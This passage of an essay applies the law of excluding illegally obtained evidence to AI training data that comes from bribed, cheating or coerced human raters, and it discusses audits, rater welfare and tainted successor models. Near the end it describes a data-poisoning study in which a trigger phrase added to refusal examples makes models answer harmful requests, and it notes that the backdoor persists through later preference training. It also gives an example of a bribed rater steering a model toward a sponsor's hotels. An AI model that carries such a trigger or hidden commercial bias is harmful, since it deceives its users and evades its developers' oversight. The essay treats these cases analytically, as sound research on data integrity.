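Although the overall percentages were low, the losses were concentrated in drug cases. Drug charges made up 71.5% of the California arrests lost to search problems, and Davies put the rejection rate at 2.4% for drug arrests and under 0.3% for everything else. The losses also did some harm, since the institute found that within two years police had rearrested nearly half of the people released in 1976 and 1977.

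None of these figures is an exact count of the cases lost because of the rule. The institute counted only cases in which the prosecutor recorded a search problem as the main reason for rejection, so it missed cases in which the problem contributed. Davies noted that the figures could also be too high, because the police may have made some of the lost arrests only to harass someone or confiscate drugs, without seeking a conviction. Nardulli's counties did not include the biggest cities, and searches with a warrant are probably more careful than searches without one.

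People also disagree about whether the rule is to blame for these losses. In *The Roberts Court and the Future of the Exclusionary Rule*, Bandes (2009) argues that they result from the Fourth Amendment itself, since police who had obeyed it would never have found the evidence. This argument doesn't apply well to ratings, because an honest rater would have judged the same pairs of answers and given the developer usable data.

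### Why the counts can't settle the question

Exclusions are the end of a long process, which one can write as:

excluded searches = illegal searches × share that reach court × share in which the judge excludes the evidence

Suppose police in one city carry out 10,000 illegal searches a year, 10% reach court, and judges exclude the evidence in 5% of those, which makes 50 exclusions. In another city, police carry out 1,000 illegal searches, 10% reach court, and judges exclude the evidence in half of those, which also makes 50. A researcher who counted exclusions would see no difference between the cities, even though the second has a tenth as many illegal searches.

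This is a selection problem because court records cover only searches that found something and led to a charge. If the rule deters an officer from entering a house, no record shows it. The National Institute of Justice acknowledged that it had no measurable information on arrests that officers didn't make because they were unsure about a search. Geller observed that researchers had no direct measurements of how police searched before 1961 to use as a baseline, and after *Mapp* no state was left without the rule to serve as a comparison.

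One way around this is to ask the officers, as Orfield (1987) did with Chicago narcotics police in *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*. Officers can describe searches they decided against, but they also have an obvious reason to present themselves as law-abiding. Uchida and Bynum, who also interviewed people in the justice system, found that officers in several of their cities had prosecutors review warrant applications before going to a judge, which is easier to check. Uchida and Bynum took this as a sign that the rule gives police an incentive to respect the law even though courts seldom apply it.

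Police can also respond to the rule by changing tactics, and a fall in exclusions could result from several of these changes. An officer who searches illegally and lies about it reduces exclusions without reducing illegal searches. One who rushes at a suspect may stay within the law while frightening as many people as before. An officer who wants only to confiscate drugs can ignore the rule, because there will be no trial where they could be excluded as evidence. Switching to lawful but less effective methods, as in Rubin's model, does reduce illegal searches, though crime may rise as a result.

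### Kamisar's defence

Kamisar's *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule* cites police officials' reactions to *Mapp*. New York City's police commissioner at the time recalled "tidal waves and earthquakes" and retraining everyone from top administrators to foot patrolmen. His deputy told officers that nobody had bothered with search warrants before because the courts had accepted evidence without them. The Fourth Amendment already bound these officers, and *Mapp* only added the risk that violating it would lose them a case. Kamisar infers that lawsuits and internal discipline had done almost nothing to deter illegal searches.

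This is good evidence that police departments noticed the rule. It is weaker evidence about how officers behaved on the street, for the reason Oaks gave about training. The New York arrest reports suggest that some officers mainly learned what to write in their reports.

Kamisar has also questioned whether the rule needs such evidence, asking in the title of a 1983 article whether it should rest on a "principled basis" rather than an "empirical proposition". The case for principle begins with *Weeks*, which the Supreme Court decided 35 years before deterrence entered its debates about the rule. A judge can't authorise a search if the police lack the grounds for a warrant. On this view, it is wrong for a judge to accept the evidence from such a search later, even if excluding it deters no officers, because the judge would be approving a search that no one could lawfully have approved beforehand.

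Studies that find little deterrence don't undermine the principled defence of the rule, but its supporters then need something other than deterrence to decide where exclusion should stop. For a developer, the equivalent defence would be that it shouldn't use coerced ratings whether or not refusing them reduces coercion. Oaks doubted that courts need the rule to keep their integrity, since the courts of England and Canada had no such rule and lawyers regarded them as models of fairness.

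### What this means for ratings

A developer that excludes few ratings can't conclude that its raters are honest or that its threat to exclude data is useless. Few exclusions could mean that raters fear discovery or that the checks miss most of the cheating. The dispute over California also shows why any published figure needs a denominator. If a developer discards a tenth of the ratings it buys, and 5% of those discards are for cheating, it discards 0.5% of all the ratings for cheating.

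Cheats may also respond to penalties by hiding better. A contractor who hears that colleagues lost their jobs for working too fast can copy a chatbot's choice and then wait four minutes before submitting it. Reports of suspicious speed would fall just as if the cheating had stopped. This supports OpenAI's policy of not telling suspected contractors what raised suspicion, although secrecy makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer an accusation.

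Developers can use hidden test comparisons to see how every rater behaves, including raters whom nobody suspects. People who study the police lack this advantage, because nobody can set up a thousand harmless opportunities for an illegal search and record what each officer does.

### An experiment with audits and exclusion

Geller suggested keeping the exclusionary rule in some jurisdictions and changing it in others. That would be hard to arrange for a constitutional right but fairly easy for ratings. The design that follows is an original suggestion that none of these researchers tested.

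The developer would divide its raters into groups of about 20 and keep existing teams together, because people who share a chat channel also share news about who got caught. It would tell a random half of the groups that reviewers will recheck a tenth of their work. It would tell a separately chosen random half that it will discard all the ratings of anyone it catches cheating, so some groups would hear both messages and some neither. The developer would have to do what it announced, and the rules on pay and dismissal would be the same for everyone.

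The developer would then measure accuracy on hidden comparisons that chatbots usually get wrong, giving every group the same number of them. It would replace these comparisons regularly and never use them to punish anyone, because penalties could reveal which comparisons were tests. It would also record ordinary warning signs, such as very fast work. If the warning signs become rarer, a rise in hidden accuracy means that fewer people are cheating, while unchanged accuracy means that cheats have probably become better at hiding.

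Suppose honest raters get 90% of the hidden comparisons right and copiers get 30%. If 10% of raters copy, average accuracy is 84%, and if audits halve the copying, it rises to 87%. With 20 hidden comparisons per rater, a study would need about 520 raters with audits and 520 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Members of the same team tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. With a correlation of 0.05 within teams, the study would need about 1,000 raters in each group. The same 2,000 raters could also show whether the threat of exclusion has an effect of that size, because every rater counts in both tests. OpenAI's larger projects have several times that many contractors.

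The earlier reasoning about incentives predicts that audits will help and the threat of exclusion will add little, because raters get paid even if their feedback is excluded. If accuracy rises noticeably in the groups that hear only about exclusion, that reasoning is wrong, perhaps because raters care more than expected about whether anyone uses their work. Some dishonest raters may also quit when they hear about audits. The developer should therefore record who leaves each group, since replacing dishonest raters improves the data without changing anyone's behaviour.

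This experiment would reveal little about bribery, which is probably too rare to show up among 2,000 raters and depends on outsiders who never see the announcements. It also wouldn't show whether exclusion stops vendors from threatening their workers. To test that, a developer could introduce a right to refuse whole deliveries at different times for different vendors, but it may have only a handful of vendors to compare. Hidden comparisons can't detect coercion, so the developer would have to rely on something like complaints to an outside body. A rise in complaints could mean either that threats had become more common or that workers had begun to trust that body.

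## Integrity and the rights of coerced raters

Suppose a vendor threatened its raters, but they still judged every comparison accurately, and the vendor has since gone out of business. If only reliability mattered, a developer should keep the ratings. Excluding them can't deter a vendor that no longer exists, and might not influence other vendors much. Many people would still object to training a model on the ratings.

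Two principles could support excluding coerced raters' feedback. Under the integrity principle, an institution shouldn't build on wrongdoing, even if its refusal prevents no further wrongs. Under the protective principle, exclusion should put the wronged person in the position they would have held if nobody had wronged them. The principles can conflict because a developer could avoid building on wrongdoing in a way that leaves the raters worse off.

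### Why a court might refuse good evidence

In *Elkins v. United States* (1960), federal prosecutors wanted to use evidence that state officers had found in a search. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts must exclude such evidence if the search would have been unconstitutional had federal officers carried it out. Much of its reasoning concerned deterrence, and the line Justice Clark quoted in *Mapp* about removing the incentive to disregard the Constitution comes from this case. But the Court also said that judges shouldn't be "accomplices in the willful disobedience of a Constitution they are sworn to uphold." *Mapp* repeated this "imperative of judicial integrity" a year later.

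On this reasoning, it matters little that the officers worked for a different government, because the objection is to the court's use of the evidence. In *Janis*, which also involved two governments, the Court relied on deterrence and admitted the evidence, though in a civil case. The integrity and deterrence rationales could therefore lead to different conclusions about ratings that a developer buys from a separate vendor.

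Ho (2017), in *Exclusion of Wrongfully Obtained Evidence*, distinguishes two meanings of integrity. One is steadfastness, which requires a court to uphold the rights it exists to protect. The other is moral coherence, which the state lacks if it breaks the law to obtain a conviction that condemns someone for breaking the law.

The protective principle focuses instead on the person whose rights were violated. Ho calls it the remedial theory and traces it to the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth. If the police hadn't searched a house illegally, the prosecution wouldn't have the drugs, so excluding the drugs puts the accused back where they would have been. The Court in *Elkins* took the opposite view, that the rule exists "to prevent, not to repair". In *Excluding Evidence To Protect Rights*, Baldiga (1983) argued that the protective principle would suit the United States better than its emphasis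 on deterrence.

Ho points out a gap in the protective principle. If the police torture a witness to get evidence against someone else, they violate the witness's rights and not the defendant's, so the principle can't explain why the defendant should benefit from excluding the evidence. This gap matters for ratings because a coerced rater is always in the witness's position.

### Confessions and torture

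English law excludes some confessions even if they are true. Under section 76 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a defendant can claim that the police obtained a confession by oppression, which includes torture, inhuman or degrading treatment, and violence or the threat of it. The judge must then exclude the confession, "notwithstanding that it may be true", unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it wasn't obtained that way. The Act has a separate ground for excluding confessions obtained in ways likely to make them unreliable, so oppression is a reason for exclusion in its own right.

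The Act still allows evidence of facts that the police discovered through an excluded confession. If a suspect admits a burglary under threat and reveals where the stolen goods are, the jury can hear about the goods, but normally not that the confession led the police to them.

The House of Lords' decision in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) is a closer match for coerced ratings, because it concerned evidence against one person that foreign officials might have obtained by torturing another. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Parliament let the British government detain without trial foreign nationals suspected of terrorism, who could appeal to a special commission. The commission ruled that it could consider evidence from torture abroad if Britain had no part in the torture, and that the torture affected only how much weight the evidence deserved. But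 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held such evidence inadmissible.

Lord Bingham relied partly on Article 15 of the United Nations Convention against Torture. It forbids using a statement "established to have been made as a result of torture" in any proceedings, except against an alleged torturer as proof that the victim made it. He thought the rule kept out statements that are often unreliable, removed a reason to torture, and reflected a concern for the integrity of legal proceedings.

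Lord Hoffmann asked which purpose of excluding torture evidence mattered most. If the aim was to discipline officials, an English court could achieve nothing here, since foreign torturers would probably not care about its rulings. He concluded that the aim was integrity, and that the stain on such evidence "will defile an English court whatever the nationality of the torturer." This is a very clear example of a court excluding evidence on principle when it expects no deterrence.

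The judges didn't forbid every use of the information. Lord Nicholls thought it would be "ludicrous" for the police to ignore the location of a ticking bomb because someone had learned it through torture. He distinguished urgent or short-term decisions by the police and government from a court's final finding of guilt.

### Canada's three questions

Canadian judges weigh the circumstances before deciding whether to exclude evidence obtained through a violation of rights. Under section 24(2) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, they exclude it if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 24(2)*, the judge considers how a reasonable, informed person would see the matter in the long term. Exclusion is not meant to punish the police or compensate the accused.

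In *R v. Grant* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to weigh the seriousness of the official misconduct, its effect on the accused's rights, and society's interest in deciding the case on its merits. The police had arbitrarily detained a man and failed to tell him of his right to a lawyer before they found his gun. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's summary, the Court admitted the evidence because the officers had made an honest mistake in an unsettled area of law.

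A developer could ask how badly the vendor behaved, how much the raters suffered, and what users would lose without the ratings. The loss to users is usually a weaker consideration than the loss of evidence in a trial, because a developer can usually commission the same comparisons again, while police can't restage a crime. At $1 each, replacing one rater's 800 comparisons costs $800, though changing a model that has already learned from them may cost far more.

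Canadian courts also treat good faith as a reason to admit evidence, but the Department of Justice Canada notes that negligence and wilful blindness don't count as good faith. A pattern of abuse favours exclusion. By that standard, a developer could claim good faith over one hidden case of coercion at a vendor it had checked, but not after a third complaint about a vendor it had never visited.

### How much raters earn and how they work

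The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes conditions in the United States. The union's Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

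Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage who waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns about $11.80 an hour ($435 over 37 hours).

More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These figures are a reason to check the quality of the ratings, whatever one thinks of the employer.

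People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most, and 160 is a small sample of a large workforce. Data work also includes tasks other than rating chatbots. For example, one of the workers quoted rates search results for Google. The percentages are evidence that these problems are common, but they are not exact rates for the people who supply preference data.

Some raters earn far more than $15 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), an article about lawyers, bankers, programmers and other specialists who train AI models, reports rates of $150 an hour or more. They find the work through companies such as Mercor and Surge, and the article calls it precarious despite the pay. The article is journalism and doesn't estimate how many raters earn that much.

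### When pressure becomes coercion

Low pay, unpaid waiting and short deadlines may be unfair, and some of these practices may be illegal, but they aren't the same as threats, confiscated documents or forced labour. Someone who accepts $15 an hour because the rent is due may have no better choice, but the vendor has added an option that they can refuse without losing anything they already had.

The comparison with coerced confessions begins to hold when a rater who refuses to work would lose something that the vendor has no right to take. A vendor that stops sending tasks to slow workers treats them harshly, but it only withdraws an opportunity. A vendor that withholds last month's wages until its raters finish another batch meets this condition. The comparison is much stronger when a vendor keeps raters' passports so that they can't leave, or threatens them with violence.

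A wider test would exclude too many ratings. Lord Hoffmann recalled that by the end of the eighteenth century, English judges were rejecting confessions that followed threats or promises of any kind. Every paid rating follows a promise of money, so a developer that applied this rule would have no paid ratings left. The rule makes more sense for confessions, because a suspect who hopes for leniency has a reason to say whatever the police want to hear, while a rater on an ordinary contract gets the same pay for choosing either answer.

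Courts also distinguish between degrees of mistreatment. In the case on torture evidence, Lord Bingham declined to extend the automatic ban to evidence obtained by inhuman treatment short of torture, though he accepted that a judge might exclude it as unfair. A developer could similarly refuse all ratings obtained through forced labour or threats of violence, and apply the Canadian questions to ratings obtained through lesser threats, such as the one about last month's wages.

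Someone also has to establish whether torture produced a statement, and the judges in the House of Lords disagreed about how. The majority required the commission to exclude a statement only if it found, after making what inquiries it could, that torture had probably produced it. Lord Bingham thought nobody could meet that test in practice, because "The foreign torturer does not boast of his trade." Under his test, once the detainee gave a plausible reason for suspicion, the commission would investigate and exclude the statement if it couldn't rule out a real risk of torture. If an investigation left a 30% chance of torture, the majority would admit the statement and Lord Bingham would exclude it.

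His approach suits coerced ratings better. The vendor holds the pay records and work logs, and the Communications Workers of America says that data workers fear breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements if they organise. A rater who makes a credible complaint shouldn't have to prove it before the developer investigates. But Lord Bingham also accepted that evidence could raise suspicion simply by coming from a country known for torture, and developers should be wary of copying that part. Rejecting all ratings from a country with weak labour protections would repeat the mistake in the Scale AI memos, and honest people would lose their jobs because of how other employers behave.

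### What exclusion does for the rater

The protective principle works well for a defendant because excluding the evidence prevents the harm that the illegal search would otherwise cause. But a coerced rater has already suffered most of the harm. Deleting 800 comparisons doesn't give back the 40 hours they took or undo the fear, and keeping them usually doesn't expose the rater to further harm.

A possible exception is a coerced rater who believes they are training AI to replace their own job, as 36% of workers in the union's survey did. Such a rater has an interest in having the ratings deleted, though one person's 800 comparisons will hardly affect how soon a model can do the job.

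Exclusion can also leave coerced raters worse off, because a vendor that isn't paid for discarded ratings may pass the loss on to the people it threatened. The developer should therefore go further than "no pay, no use" and pay coerced raters even for ratings it discards. It should pay them directly where possible, because money sent through the vendor may never reach them. These payments cover only the raters' work. The vendor also owes them compensation for the threats, as does the developer if it helped bring the threats about.

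Coerced raters would lose influence as well as money if their feedback were excluded. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons about family customs in one country. Coerced workers living there supplied 800 and preferred answer A 70% of the time, while people elsewhere supplied 200 and preferred it 40% of the time. Across all the comparisons, A is preferred 64% of the time. If the developer deletes the coerced ones, that falls to 40% and the model learns to prefer B, so the workers the vendor mistreated also get a model that misrepresents their customs.

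The developer could avoid this by offering the same people the work again, at a fair wage and with no penalty for saying no. Those who accept would keep their influence on the model, and the developer would get ratings it can ethically use. Some will want nothing more to do with the project, so the developer should also recruit others from the same country.

### Letting the rater decide

Since coerced raters may disagree about what should happen to their work, a developer could ask them. American law contains a partial model. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police searched a car and found a sawed-off rifle and shells. Two passengers wanted the evidence excluded from their trial, but they didn't own the car and had never claimed to own the rifle or the shells. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they couldn't challenge the search, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and the search hadn't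 violated theirs.

Applied to ratings, this would mean that users, campaigners and other raters couldn't insist on deletion if the rater the vendor threatened wanted the ratings kept. That seems right, because they weren't the ones coerced. They can still demand an investigation or object to the model on other grounds.

In a footnote to *Rakas*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court said that someone whose rights a search violated can't have the evidence excluded from a case in which they aren't a defendant. If the search had violated the rights of the car's owner, but the owner wasn't on trial, the prosecution could still have used the rifle against the passengers. A coerced rater is in much the same position as that owner, and a strict reading of *Rakas* would leave nobody able to object to the use of the rater's feedback.

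*Weeks* is a better precedent for a veto, because the letters that Fremont Weeks wanted back were his own. Raters normally sign away any rights in their work, but a contract signed under threat should carry little weight. A person forced to produce work has a reasonable claim to decide what happens to it, even if it could never be used against them.

Raters must be able to choose freely. A rater who still works for the vendor may agree under pressure, so someone independent should ask in private after the rater has left or the threats have ended. The rater's compensation must not depend on their answer. They should also know that deleting their records won't change an existing model. Someone must keep a list of who supplied which ratings so that the developer can find them.

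Some raters will be impossible to reach. Suppose a vendor threatened 100 people and the developer can contact 60, of whom 35 want their ratings deleted and 25 want them kept. The developer can follow each rater's wish, because every rating is a separate record. For the other 40, deletion is the better default before training, since they never freely agreed to the work and their ratings are fairly cheap to replace.

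A developer that deleted all 100 people's ratings to protect its own integrity would override the 25 who want theirs to count. The vendor has already ignored these people's wishes once. The protective principle should take priority here, because respecting a threatened person's wishes doesn't condone the threat.

### Is the developer complicit?

A developer shares responsibility for a vendor's threats if it orders ratings knowing that the vendor will threaten people to get them, or if it insists on a price and deadline that it knows no vendor could meet with willing workers. Responsibility is less clear when the developer placed a reasonable order, made sensible checks, and learned of the coercion only after delivery, because using the ratings afterward can't have caused the earlier threats.

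Ho discusses the same difficulty with prosecutors. If the police acted independently when they wrongfully obtained evidence, a prosecutor who uses it isn't profiting from the prosecutor's own wrong. One reply is that choosing to use the evidence makes the prosecutor complicit. Another is that police and prosecutors both act for the state, so the wrong belongs to the state as a whole. This second reply doesn't carry over easily to a developer and a vendor, which are separate companies. It becomes more plausible if the developer sets the quotas and supervises the raters so closely that the vendor is only formally independent.

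Calling later use complicity also stretches the word, which normally means helping or encouraging a wrong. If buying these ratings encourages the next vendor to threaten people, that is the deterrence argument again. A closer comparison is someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle and later finds out. They had no part in the theft, but they wrong the owner if they keep riding it and say nothing. Similarly, a developer that knows about the coercion and carries on as before wrongs the raters by ignoring what it owes them, even though it never threatened anyone.

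The comparison also suggests why deletion isn't always the right remedy. The owner of a stolen bicycle wants it back because only one person can ride it at a time. Deleting a rater's feedback returns nothing to the rater, so payment and being asked for consent matter more.

Integrity doesn't depend on complicity. The British government lost when it argued that torture evidence was admissible because Britain had no part in the torture. *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026), a Cairo Review essay on the exploitation of data workers, argues that multinational companies should protect those workers and be accountable for their wellbeing. A company could accept that duty without admitting it caused their mistreatment.

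The charge of self-contradiction is usually weaker against a developer than against a court, because a developer doesn't condemn people for breaking the law. But it does apply in some cases. If coerced raters supplied the comparisons that teach a model to refuse to help exploit workers, the developer would be using forced labour to teach the model that forced labour is wrong, which is close to the incoherence Ho describes.

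Exclusion for the sake of integrity can also become a way for an institution to protect its own reputation. According to one explanation Ho reports, China's central government adopted exclusionary rules to calm public anger over wrongful convictions and protect its authority. A developer could likewise announce that it had deleted all coerced ratings, get credit for it, and never contact the people who made them. Outsiders should therefore ask what the raters received before praising the deletion.

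Lord Nicholls's ticking bomb has a rare equivalent in AI training. If a model learned from coerced ratings to recognise users at risk of suicide, people could die if the developer removed that ability overnight. The developer could reasonably keep the model running while willing raters redo the comparisons, provided it sets a deadline and pays the original raters in the meantime. Most ratings concern less urgent matters, and a developer choosing data for its next model normally has time to replace coerced ratings before training begins.

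## How far exclusion reaches into models built on the ratings

A developer who deletes a tainted rating from a dataset may already have trained several models on that rating, directly or indirectly. Courts face a similar problem when the police use something they found illegally to find something else. American judges call the later find "fruit of the poisonous tree" and usually exclude it too, with three exceptions that depend on how the evidence is connected to the illegal conduct.

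A developer that cares only about reliability doesn't need this doctrine, because it can test each model and keep the ones that behave well. The doctrine matters when the developer excludes ratings for deterrence or integrity. No court seems to have applied it to ratings, so using it here means extrapolating from criminal cases.

### From a label to a successor model

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officials arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father and, while holding them, took all the books and papers from their company's office without authority. A judge ordered the originals returned. But the officials had already copied the important papers, and prosecutors used what they had learned to write a new indictment and subpoena the originals. When the company refused, the trial court fined it $250 for contempt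 and ordered Frederick imprisoned.

Justice Holmes, reversing that judgment, wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all." The government couldn't return the papers and still use what it had learned from them. A developer that deletes tainted ratings but keeps the reward model is in much the same position, because the reward model contains what the developer learned from the ratings.

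In a piece titled "Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States," Landynski credits Justice Frankfurter with naming the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a case about leads from an illegal wiretap. Frankfurter also accepted that the connection between the wiretap and the government's evidence could become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint."

In AI training, a compromised rating can affect a later model through several intermediate steps. Suppose a hotel chain bribes a rater to prefer answers that recommend its hotels. The reward model learns to give such answers higher scores, including on prompts the rater never saw, and the policy learns to write them. The developer then uses the policy to write 50,000 answers as synthetic data for training a successor model. If 2,000 of them concern hotels, and the bribe raised the share that recommend the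 chain from 10% to 30%, the successor learns from 400 extra recommendations. Its training data includes none of the bribed rater's own ratings, so deleting those ratings would leave all 400 in place.

A rule that excluded every model influenced by compromised ratings would soon cover most of a developer's models. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for evidence that traces back to illegal police conduct. In 1959, federal agents broke into James Wah Toy's laundry without adequate grounds and handcuffed him. He told them that a man named Johnny had heroin. The agents went to Johnny Yee, who handed over some heroin and said it had been brought by Toy and another man, whom Toy identified as Wong Sun. The agents arrested Wong Sun, and a court released him without bail. A few days later he returned voluntarily and confessed.

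The prosecutor admitted that the agents wouldn't have found the heroin without Toy's help, so the Court excluded it from the case against Toy. But Justice Brennan wrote that evidence isn't inadmissible merely because the police wouldn't have found it without breaking the law. The test is whether they found it by exploiting the illegality or by sufficiently different means. Wong Sun's confession was admissible because he had been released and returned voluntarily to give it. The heroin was also admissible against him, because taking it from Yee hadn't violated Wong Sun's rights.

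American regulators have gone further than *Wong Sun* with AI models. Federman's *Tainted fruit* uses the doctrine to explain a 2021 settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, required a photo storage company to destroy models developed with users' photos. Belkadi and Jasserand's *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint* (2023) notes that such orders cover any model developed even partly with the improperly obtained data. That is broader than a rule based on causation, because it would cover a model that the data did not affect. The paper argues that regulators should first establish what a model retains from the data.

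A developer can apply any narrower rule only if it knows which models descend from which ratings. Federman recommends that a company record where its data came from and how it has used and changed that data, so that a deletion order might reach only a few models. For ratings, the record would also have to include synthetic data and the model that produced it.

Holmes noted that the knowledge in *Silverthorne* hadn't come from "the wrongful act of a stranger", because the government had planned or at least ratified the search. A rater who secretly takes a bribe is closer to a stranger, so deterrence is a weak reason to destroy the first model trained on the ratings. But a developer comes much closer to ratifying the bribery if it learns of the bribe and then uses that model to write training data for the next one.

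### Independent source: collecting the labels again

In 1983, federal agents watching suspected drug dealers forced their way into a warehouse in South Boston and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left the bales untouched and applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. About eight hours after the first entry, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales of marijuana. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the bales were admissible if the search under the warrant was independent of the first entry.

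The search under the warrant wouldn't be independent if what the agents saw during the illegal search had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and this had affected the decision. The trial court had never found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to decide that. Justice Scalia reasoned that the government shouldn't benefit from an illegal search, but shouldn't end up worse off than if the search had never happened.

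The counterpart in training is a fresh set of labels from clean raters who haven't seen the tainted ones. Hiding the old labels from them corresponds to not telling the magistrate about the first entry. It also means not showing them scores from the old reward model or suggestions from a chatbot trained on the tainted data.

A developer can use only labels from honest raters and still let the compromised labels decide which of them count. Suppose a bribed rater judged 800 pairs in which one answer recommends the sponsor's product, and chose that answer every time. Honest raters judge the pairs again and choose it in 320, or 40%. If the developer checks quality by keeping only the pairs on which the old and new labels agree, it keeps those 320 and discards the other 480. All the remaining labels come from honest raters, but they all favour the product. The developer should keep all the new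 labels, whether or not they match the old ones.

The answers can also be tainted. If a tainted policy wrote both answers in a pair, both may recommend the product, and an honest rater cannot choose one that doesn't. The developer should generate new answers with a version of the model saved before the tainted training, or with an unrelated model.

*Murray*'s other condition, that the illegal search didn't prompt the lawful one, matters less for reliability, since discovering a bribe is a good reason to buy new labels. It matters more for deterrence, because a developer could use cheap coerced labels to find out which comparisons are worth buying, then pay willing raters for only those. The final dataset would contain no coerced labels, but the developer would still have profited from the coercion.

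If a clean rater makes the same choice as the tainted one, the new record is identical to the old. If all 800 match, retraining on them would produce the same model, apart from chance variation in training. Fresh labels therefore supply data for the next model and also show how different the existing one would have been with clean ratings.

### Inevitable discovery: whether the model would have turned out the same

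On Christmas Eve 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa. Robert Williams surrendered to police in another city, and the officers who came to collect him promised his lawyer not to question him on the drive back. During the drive, one of them talked about the coming snow and the parents' wish to give their daughter a Christian burial. Williams led them to her body. A group of 200 volunteers had been searching the area, and one team was two and a half miles from the body when the officers called off the search.

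In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let the prosecution use the body as evidence because volunteer searchers would have found it anyway, probably within three to five hours. Under this exception, known as inevitable discovery, the prosecution must show that the evidence would more likely than not have been found lawfully. The Court said its finding rested on "demonstrated historical facts", such as the map on which the organiser had divided the search area into a grid, rather than on speculation.

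The training counterpart is evidence that a model trained without the tainted ratings would behave the same way. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so one clean run isn't enough. Suppose a developer trains five clean models, which recommend a sponsor's product in 8%, 9%, 9%, 10% and 11% of answers to shopping questions. The bribe probably had no effect on an existing model that recommends the product in 10% of answers, but it almost certainly affected one that does so in 19%. The developer would have to compare the models on every topic the ratings covered, and for the groups of users most likely to be treated differently.

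"Without the tainted ratings" can mean that the developer leaves the records out or replaces them with the labels honest raters would have given. *Nix* supports replacement, because the Court asked what lawful work would have produced. The choice can reverse the result. In the earlier example of family customs, leaving out the coerced workers' 800 comparisons cut the support for answer A from 64% to 40%. A developer that compared its model with one trained on the remaining 200 would conclude that the coerced ratings had distorted it, when the deletion had caused the difference.

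The exact test also costs at least as much as the remedy, because it requires training a clean model at full size, which the developer could then use in place of the old one. Inevitable discovery therefore saves money only when cheaper evidence is available, such as a comparison of small models or of refitted reward models. Neither comparison is conclusive, since larger models can respond differently to the same bad labels.

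Better evidence would come from work that had already started, like the volunteers' search. If a second vendor was labelling the same prompts before anyone suspected the first, its labels show fairly directly what honest work would have produced. Not every court requires the lawful investigation to have been under way when the illegality occurred. Farb's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes a state court that decided this case by case. Developers should require work already under way where they can, because almost any developer can claim after the fact that it would have hired better raters.

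The Court in *Nix* did not require the police to have acted in good faith. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that an officer tempted to break the rules can rarely tell whether the evidence would be found anyway, and that an officer who knows it would be has little to gain by breaking them. This reasoning fails for a developer buying ratings. The developer knows that willing raters would do the work for, say, $1 a comparison, and it may know that a vendor charging 40 cents uses threats. If it could keep the model by later proving that willing raters would have given the same labels, it would also keep the 60 cents it saved on each comparison. A developer that knew about the coercion, or chose not to find out, shouldn't be able to use the inevitable-discovery exception.

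### Attenuation: whether later training breaks the link

Attenuation covers evidence that came only remotely from the illegality. The usual test comes from *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). Two Chicago detectives broke into Richard Brown's apartment, waited for him, and arrested him at gunpoint without good grounds. At the station they read him his rights, and within two hours of the arrest he made a statement implicating himself in a murder. The Illinois courts held that reading Brown his rights had broken the link between the arrest and the statement.

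The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because if a warning always cured an illegal arrest, the police could arrest anyone they liked and then read the warning. Justice Blackmun told courts to consider how much time had passed between the arrest and the confession, what had happened in that time, and especially how deliberate and flagrant the misconduct was.

In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court applied those factors and let the prosecution use drugs that an officer found minutes after an illegal stop. The officer had seen Strieff leave a suspected drug house, stopped him, checked his identity, and learned of an existing warrant for a traffic violation. He arrested Strieff on the warrant and searched him. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the warrant had broken the causal chain between the stop and the drugs, and that the officer had been at most negligent.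 Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the officer had found the warrant only by exploiting the illegal stop.

A commentary on SCOTUSblog criticised the majority for treating the factors as separate from the question of causation. That criticism is even stronger for AI models. The number of training steps since the tainted data is only a rough guide to how much of its influence remains, and how flagrant a bribe was has no effect on how long a model retains what it learned. Flagrancy may still be a reason to deny a developer the benefit of the doubt, but experiments are needed to determine how much the tainted data still affects the model.

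Developers routinely train models further, including for safety, and could point to that training as the police in *Brown* pointed to the warning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested how much such training achieves, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In some of the refusal examples, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Changing 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase.

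They then trained the models on preference data. Clean data reduced compliance to nearly zero in every model, whether they used DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. If they also flipped some of the preferences for prompts containing the same phrase, the behaviour persisted. For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the results after DPO were:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Harmful requests answered when the phrase appeared |
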